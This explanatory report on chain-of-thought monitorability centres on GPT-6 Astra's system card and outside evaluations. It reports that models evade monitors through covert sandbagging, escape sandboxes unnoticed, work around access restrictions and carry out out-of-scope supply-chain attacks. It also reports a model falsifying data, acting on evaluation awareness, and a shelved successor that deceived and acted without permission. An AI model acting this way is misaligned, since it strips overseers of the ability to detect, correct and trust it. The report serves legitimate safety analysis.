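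Anwar and colleagues distinguish between a model that goes on doing the same thing but reveals it and a model that changes what it does. The reward doesn't favour either. A developer will usually welcome both, but an evaluator looking for a hidden fault has more reason to be careful, because the training may have removed the fault's common symptoms and left rarer ones that are harder to find.

The method also improved models that nobody had deliberately damaged, with monitors and probes predicting unsafe behaviour better on three benchmarks. On the science questions, the researchers found no meaningful increase in the model's ability to control its reasoning, after allowing for length, though they accept that no training objective can guarantee this. The reward also depends on the answers a model gives during training, so it offers little incentive to reveal a backdoor that is never triggered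 during training. The method also needs written reasoning, so it doesn't work on a model that reasons in unreadable numbers.

### What developers disclose

Regulators and outside auditors can use these measures only if developers publish the results or let others do the measuring. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks developers to help third parties get access to the chain of thought and to report four indicators: whether the text reads naturally, whether it reflects the computation behind the answer, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much it helps monitors to read the reasoning. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none reports all four.

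Disclosure has improved in places. OpenAI began reporting controllability in its system cards with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers publish the results of monitorability tests. With *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test datasets and the code for calculating its monitorability score. Outsiders can run the same tests on other models, but only if they can see the reasoning those models write.

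The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, as does one that catches 90% and clears 80%, but the two are not equally useful for deciding how many extra tests to require. If the bad cases are faulty models, approval by the first monitor cuts the odds of a fault by a factor of 4.5, and approval by the second by a factor of 8. For a fault that shows once in 1,000 tests, that difference is equivalent to about 580 tests that find no fault. Developers would therefore need to publish both rates along with the score.

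## GPT-6 Astra, a model that became harder to inspect

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that it behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives evidence for both claims, so the release is a real example of the choice between Models A and B. Astra and Sol are both partly readable. Evaluators with the right access can still read Astra's chain of thought, but they learn less from it than from Sol's.

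### What evaluators lost

Astra is much better at changing its written reasoning on request. In OpenAI's tests with reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such requests 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one example, OpenAI asked the models a history question and told them to think about anything else. GPT-5.6 Sol still named a likely answer in its reasoning. In its reasoning, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk, then it answered the question correctly.

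Astra can also solve harder problems without writing out its working. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on competition mathematics problems and allowed them no written working. In results that OpenAI published with the release, Astra could solve about half of the problems that would take a strong student 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. In December, AISI put Astra's figure at about 40 minutes, against 6 minutes at most for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. These times don't directly measure how much scheming a model could do unwritten, but Astra might now be able to form a plan of some complexity without leaving any trace in its text.

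In OpenAI's ordinary monitorability tests, which did not ask Astra to hide its reasoning, a monitor that read only the chain of thought usually performed worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra's chains of thought were shorter and sometimes empty. In three test environments, the difference largely disappeared when both models reasoned at length. It remained in two others, where a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers but its reasoning gave other reasons for them.

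Monitors given only actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor. Part of this improvement is misleading, because in one environment Astra was worse at hiding what it had done. A monitor given both reasoning and actions did worse on Astra for most lengths.

The loss was largest when OpenAI told the models to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading the reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to sandbag covertly.

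Astra can't yet hide everything. OpenAI asked it to solve hard mathematics problems secretly while it did a programming task, choosing problems it can solve only with written working. A monitor that saw everything caught it every time. The danger may be limited to harmful tasks that Astra can do without written working, although AISI's mathematics results suggest there are now more such tasks.

Other developers' models are changing too. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) described how AI oversight was likely to erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

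One of AISI's December tests measured how often models could escape a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated actions. Watching actions can therefore make up for some of the lost reasoning, but it works less well when a harmful act takes only a few steps.

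### The disputed architecture

Press reports have linked Astra's opacity to its design, which Fortune (2026) describes as using looped transformers. As an opinion piece in Business Day explains, a looped transformer sends an intermediate result back through its layers several times before writing each token, whereas an ordinary transformer goes through them once. Three passes through the same layers would roughly triple the longest chain of computation between one readable token and the next.

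No primary source confirms that Astra works this way. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI disputes the original report that a new technique may have made Astra's thoughts less transparent, and says the model writes out less of its reasoning but that this wasn't intentional. The system card's account of how OpenAI trained Astra doesn't describe its architecture.

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. This doesn't rule out looping. Extra passes through the network would be most likely to improve Astra's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI's statement doesn't directly address that ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said earlier that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would allow a small amount of looping but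 not a large one.

The remedy depends on what caused the change. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning rose more during reinforcement learning than it did in earlier models, and the company is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalise the reasoning itself. OpenAI might be able to reverse the change in later models if something else in the training caused it. But if the cause is a new architecture, OpenAI has chosen opacity and would have to justify that choice.

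Several of the experts who spoke to Fortune were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

### Fewer flags from a less readable model

OpenAI's main evidence that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol comes from replaying 54,218 of its employees' past conversations with its coding agent. Each model wrote the next turn, and another model simulated the responses from software tools. A monitor then looked for misaligned behaviour. Behaviour counted as severe if a reasonable user wouldn't expect it and would strongly object to it, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor gave Astra 34 severe flags and Sol 73, a difference that is unlikely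 to be chance.

But OpenAI judged misalignment from the chain of thought, which had become less informative. If the monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's severe actions, its 73 flags would mean that Sol took about 81 such actions and the monitor missed 8. The table gives the corresponding numbers for Astra's 34 flags.

| Share of Astra's severe actions the monitor catches | Implied total | Unnoticed |
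|---|---|---|
| 90% | 38 | 4 |
| 80% | 43 | 9 |
| 60% | 57 | 23 |
| 42% | 81 | 47 |

Astra could have misbehaved as often as its predecessor only if the monitor missed more than half of Astra's severe actions. But if the monitor missed just 20%, about as many severe actions went unnoticed as before. OpenAI's result is therefore fairly good evidence that Astra misbehaves less, but much weaker evidence that fewer severe actions go unnoticed.

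Astra also improved on tests that measure what a model does, and missing reasoning can't easily explain those improvements. When it met a warning or an access restriction, it looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated office work designed to cause mistakes, the rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. When the models had the usual instructions about when to ask permission, it fell from 8.0% to 3.0%.

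Evaluation awareness might explain some of the reduction in severe flags. In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had voiced this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags. This suggests that awareness doesn't explain the whole reduction, but a model that writes less may also voice less of what it notices, so the exclusion could have missed some cases.

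Apollo Research's tests of Astra show how little confidence extra runs can add. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra's low rate is less reassuring than it would normally be because Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples across Apollo's tests, or 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting, and Apollo had only three days for testing. OpenAI reports that Apollo does not consider the low rates substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

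### Opposite results from similar tests

Two tests of whether the models could be tempted to go beyond the target of a very hard hacking exercise gave opposite results. In OpenAI's version, the evaluators planted an easier prize in equipment that the model wasn't supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that equipment in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on similar traps, although it did penalise cheating on other tasks.

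In AISI's version, the simulated exercise appeared to have internet access left on by accident, and earlier attempts had failed. Financial Express reports that Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack (corrupting software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Everything outside the model was simulated, and the evaluators had removed safeguards. The higher rate may partly reflect Astra's greater skill, since a less capable model could attempt such an attack and fail.

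An evaluator who ran only OpenAI's test would have concluded that Astra respects the limits of an exercise better than its predecessor, but running only AISI's test would have led to the opposite conclusion. Running either test thousands more times wouldn't have resolved the disagreement.

The wording of the instructions mattered too. In OpenAI's published results, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Financial Express reports a later comparison in which telling Astra that anything not listed was off limits cut full attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A company could prevent most of this behaviour by writing careful instructions, but even 4 in 49 is far too often for a model that can break into well-protected systems.

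Astra's reasoning was still legible enough to be useful. In a group of runs likely to lead to attacks, AISI could see that Astra considered the limits of the exercise every time and often exceeded them anyway. AISI could also see Astra speculating that the environment was simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the test is much weaker evidence about real use. AISI didn't yet know whether this was the case, and might not have considered the possibility without the reasoning.

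### What OpenAI offered in place of readable reasoning

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection. The company took many other precautions with Astra, which fit into the four currencies of compensation as follows.

| Currency | What OpenAI did | Main limit as compensation |
|---|---|---|
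| More tests | Replayed over 54,000 coding tasks, and spent an estimated 200,000 hours of chip time on one part of its search for jailbreaks | The replay relied on reading the reasoning, and the jailbreak search looked for misuse by people |
| Different tests | Built new alignment tests after training and gave AISI and Apollo access | The outside evaluators had little time |
| Wider margins | Set cautious thresholds for the monitor that watches Astra in use | The monitor still depends partly on the reasoning |
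| Narrower or staged use | Began with selected customers and restricted advanced hacking help | The restrictions respond to Astra's hacking ability |

OpenAI also tightened its internal security. In August, it said that a significant number of training and evaluation jobs involving Astra would stay paused until they met stricter requirements. The tighter security reduces the damage a faulty model could do during development, whether or not anyone can read its reasoning.

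The largest new measure after release is monitoring all work in which Astra uses tools, except through one older programming interface. The monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation. It runs alongside the work, so harm can occur before it reacts. OpenAI acknowledges that it may also miss misbehaviour. Monitoring more conversations doesn't make each check more informative, although Astra's actions can partly make up for what it leaves out of its reasoning.

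Activation monitoring could provide evidence that doesn't depend on what Astra writes. OpenAI already uses classifiers on Astra's activations to detect when it is about to give a user harmful content, but says only that it is investigating such methods for misalignment. Its call for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought is also a plan for future work, so neither can raise confidence in Astra now.

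OpenAI doesn't connect the size of any of these measures to the size of the loss. The sandbagging results show what such a calculation might involve. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of one model's sandbagging and 11% of another's, with no false alarms. A clean result cuts the first model's odds of sandbagging by a factor of 100, but the second's by only about 1.1. If the concern were an ordinary fault that appeared once in 1,000 tests, about 4,500 extra clean tests would make up the difference. But a sandbagging model controls its own test results, so repeating the tests wouldn't help. OpenAI would do better to train copies of Astra on correct solutions and see whether their scores jump, a method that exposed the sandbagging models in AISI's audit game.

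OpenAI introduced Astra in stages, starting narrowly but widening its use quickly. On 29 September, 26 days after the release, it launched "dots", agents that run Astra continuously on their own cloud computers and take on work unprompted. Before launch, OpenAI tested dots on sequences of tasks whose permissions changed along the way. They committed no severe violations, but the share of runs with moderate violations rose from 8.6% with five intervening tasks to 19.7% with ten. OpenAI reports several new safeguards for dots, but it had little time to learn from Astra's first users before giving the model more independence.

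OpenAI also says it won't let monitoring keep degrading past a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour in tests carries over to other situations, but it doesn't say what the limit is. A safety case would have to state one, such as the minimum share of planted sabotage that monitors must catch, so that outsiders could tell when a model had crossed it.

### Better behaviour against better evidence

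OpenAI's defence of the release is reasonable in principle. Undetected harm depends on how often a model misbehaves and what share of that misbehaviour the monitor misses, so if a model misbehaves half as often, the monitor can miss twice the share without more harm going undetected. Most of the worst monitoring results also came from tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade detection, which it may never try to do on its own.

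However, Astra sometimes evaded monitoring without being told to. When OpenAI instructed it to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less of it, and the monitor caught fewer of the attacks. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught them all, but attacks are conspicuous, whereas subtle sabotage or deliberate underperformance can look like an honest mistake.

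Sydney Von Arx, an AI safety researcher who founded the nonprofit Nightingale, told Axios that the loss of insight into models' reasoning was "an even bigger deal" than the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a close reading of the system card, predicts that within a year monitoring will very probably be unable to do what OpenAI now requires of it. Pachocki himself expects models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor. Gizmodo notes that he co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but fragile.

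The two sides are partly talking about different claims. Evaluators have good evidence from Astra's actions that it makes fewer careless or overreaching mistakes in ordinary work, and they can reasonably be more confident about this than they were for GPT-5.6 Sol. To judge whether Astra is hiding an ability or subtly sabotaging its work, they rely more on reading its reasoning. Their confidence that it isn't doing either should probably be lower than it was for Sol, and OpenAI's tests of ordinary behaviour do little to raise it.

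Customers who need a more readable model can choose one from the same family. On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, which is cheaper and less capable than Astra. It followed instructions about its reasoning in 23.2% of cases, closer to GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.1% than to Astra's 60.9%. Mentioning a monitor didn't make it evasive in the planted-target test. In a similar replay of coding tasks it received 36% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI obtained much of the improvement in behaviour with a far smaller loss of legibility. But in a test that planted improper instructions on a message board, GPT-6 Sol followed them in 11% of runs, while Astra never did.

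### The successor that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the release after internal tests. According to Financial Express, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes acted without permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and accurately reporting what it had done.

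Tests can evidently find serious faults in a model of this kind, and a developer will sometimes abandon a planned release because of them. This is evidence that testing an opaque model has some value. But these faults appeared in tests, and the developer's decision is no evidence of how many others a model could have concealed.

The shelving is also a reason not to carry confidence over from one version to the next. GPT-6 Astra's good results on deception and staying within scope evidently didn't guarantee similar results from its immediate successor. If each version needs its own evidence, the extra testing for an opaque line of models has to be repeated for every version.

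OpenAI plans to investigate the causes and do more reinforcement learning before it develops later models from the same system. This may correct the behaviour, but the extra training could also make the next model's reasoning harder to read, because Astra's control over its written reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. If it does, a better score on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed would be weaker evidence than the same score from a model whose reasoning had stayed as legible. OpenAI would need to measure monitorability before and after the extra training to know how much weaker.
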